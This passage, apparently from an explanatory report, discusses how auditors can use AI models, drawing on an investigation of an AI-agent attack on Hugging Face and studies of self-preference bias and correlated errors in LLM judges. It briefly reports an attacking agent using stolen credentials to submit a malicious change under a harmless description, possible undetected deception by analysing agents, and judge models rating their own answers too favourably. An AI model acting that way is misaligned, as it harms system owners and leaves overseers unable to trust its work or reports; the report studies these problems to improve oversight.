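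The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement of a company's accounts. A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong. The low number of restatements is only partly reassuring, though, because an auditor who gathered too little evidence may also have missed an error that would have led to one. The back-checks in Gujarat are better evidence that re-testing makes auditors more honest, although the trial could not separate their effect from the effects of the other changes.

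### When auditors rely on AI

At the event Mondaq describes, the accounting board's representatives said they did not yet know how to inspect an audit that relied on AI. People who audit AI systems already face this problem, because a single incident can produce more text than they can read without AI.

Greenblatt and his colleagues, three investigators from outside OpenAI, left much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was itself under investigation, and was behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI supplied it free, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth.

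They reported three weaknesses in the analysis:

- **Errors:** one agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- **Bias:** the agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.
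- **Possible deception:** the investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but could not rule them out.

According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He and his colleagues believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team could have read so much in six days. They checked some results in other ways, such as by drawing 100 of the attackers' messages at random and looking for the transcripts they came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

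In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings. Some of the evidence in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, is easier for outsiders to check, such as a public benchmark of whether a model can reproduce published research results. But Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up work inside a company. Measuring that takes judgement, so outsiders should rate a random sample of the work the models rated by hand and publish how often they agree with the models.

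### Models that favour their own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from American doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. To separate bias from merit, the paper compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

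All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the Hugging Face transcripts, had the strongest bias, at 2.94 places. It would typically rank one of its own answers second when the other models ranked that answer fifth.

Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias in a smaller test. The bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the models are probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whether the other seven models' rankings were medically sound.

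Strict pass-or-fail criteria don't remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains any commas. Some models were over 50 per cent more likely to wrongly pass a failing answer if it was their own. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own work as with unrelated models' work, even though 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct.

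*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own work, 9 marked it down and 3 showed no clear bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that early studies could treat a model's justified preference for a better answer as bias. Ansari and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing rankings of the same answer. But the size and direction of the bias evidently vary with the model, the task and the method of measurement, so an auditor cannot apply a standard correction and has to test each tool on the job it will be used for.

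### What another developer's model can fix

An auditor can avoid much of this bias by using a model from a different developer. That model isn't judging its own output, and the company under audit doesn't control it. A different model from the same developer may be too similar, since Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.27 places when they compared judges from the same family with judges from other families. That figure includes each model's judgements of its own answers, so it does not show how much models favour other models from the same family.

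Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The average of three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* is worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2*r*) independent forecasts. Three models at 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 for three people at 0.2.

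Using better models may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that mixing model families did not reliably make errors independent. In one set of tests, the majority of AI judges reached 319 wrong verdicts, and removing a single cluster of similar judges corrected 150 of them. A panel still has some value. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among models from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

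Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a developer is unlikely to let an auditor send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor's servers. The auditor could run an open-weight model on its own computers instead, but that model might be less capable.

The benefits agency should require its auditor to name the models it uses and what it uses them for, and to avoid models from the family the vendor used to build the benefits model. People should check the decisions that the auditor's tool flags and a sample of those it passes. Suppose the tool reads 10,000 of the benefits model's decisions and flags 300 as wrong. The auditor's staff confirm all 300 errors, then read a random 200 of the other 9,700 decisions and find 6 more. This suggests the tool missed about 290 errors, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 110 to 620. An auditor who read only the flagged decisions would report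 an error rate of 3 per cent, when the true figure is probably closer to 6 per cent.
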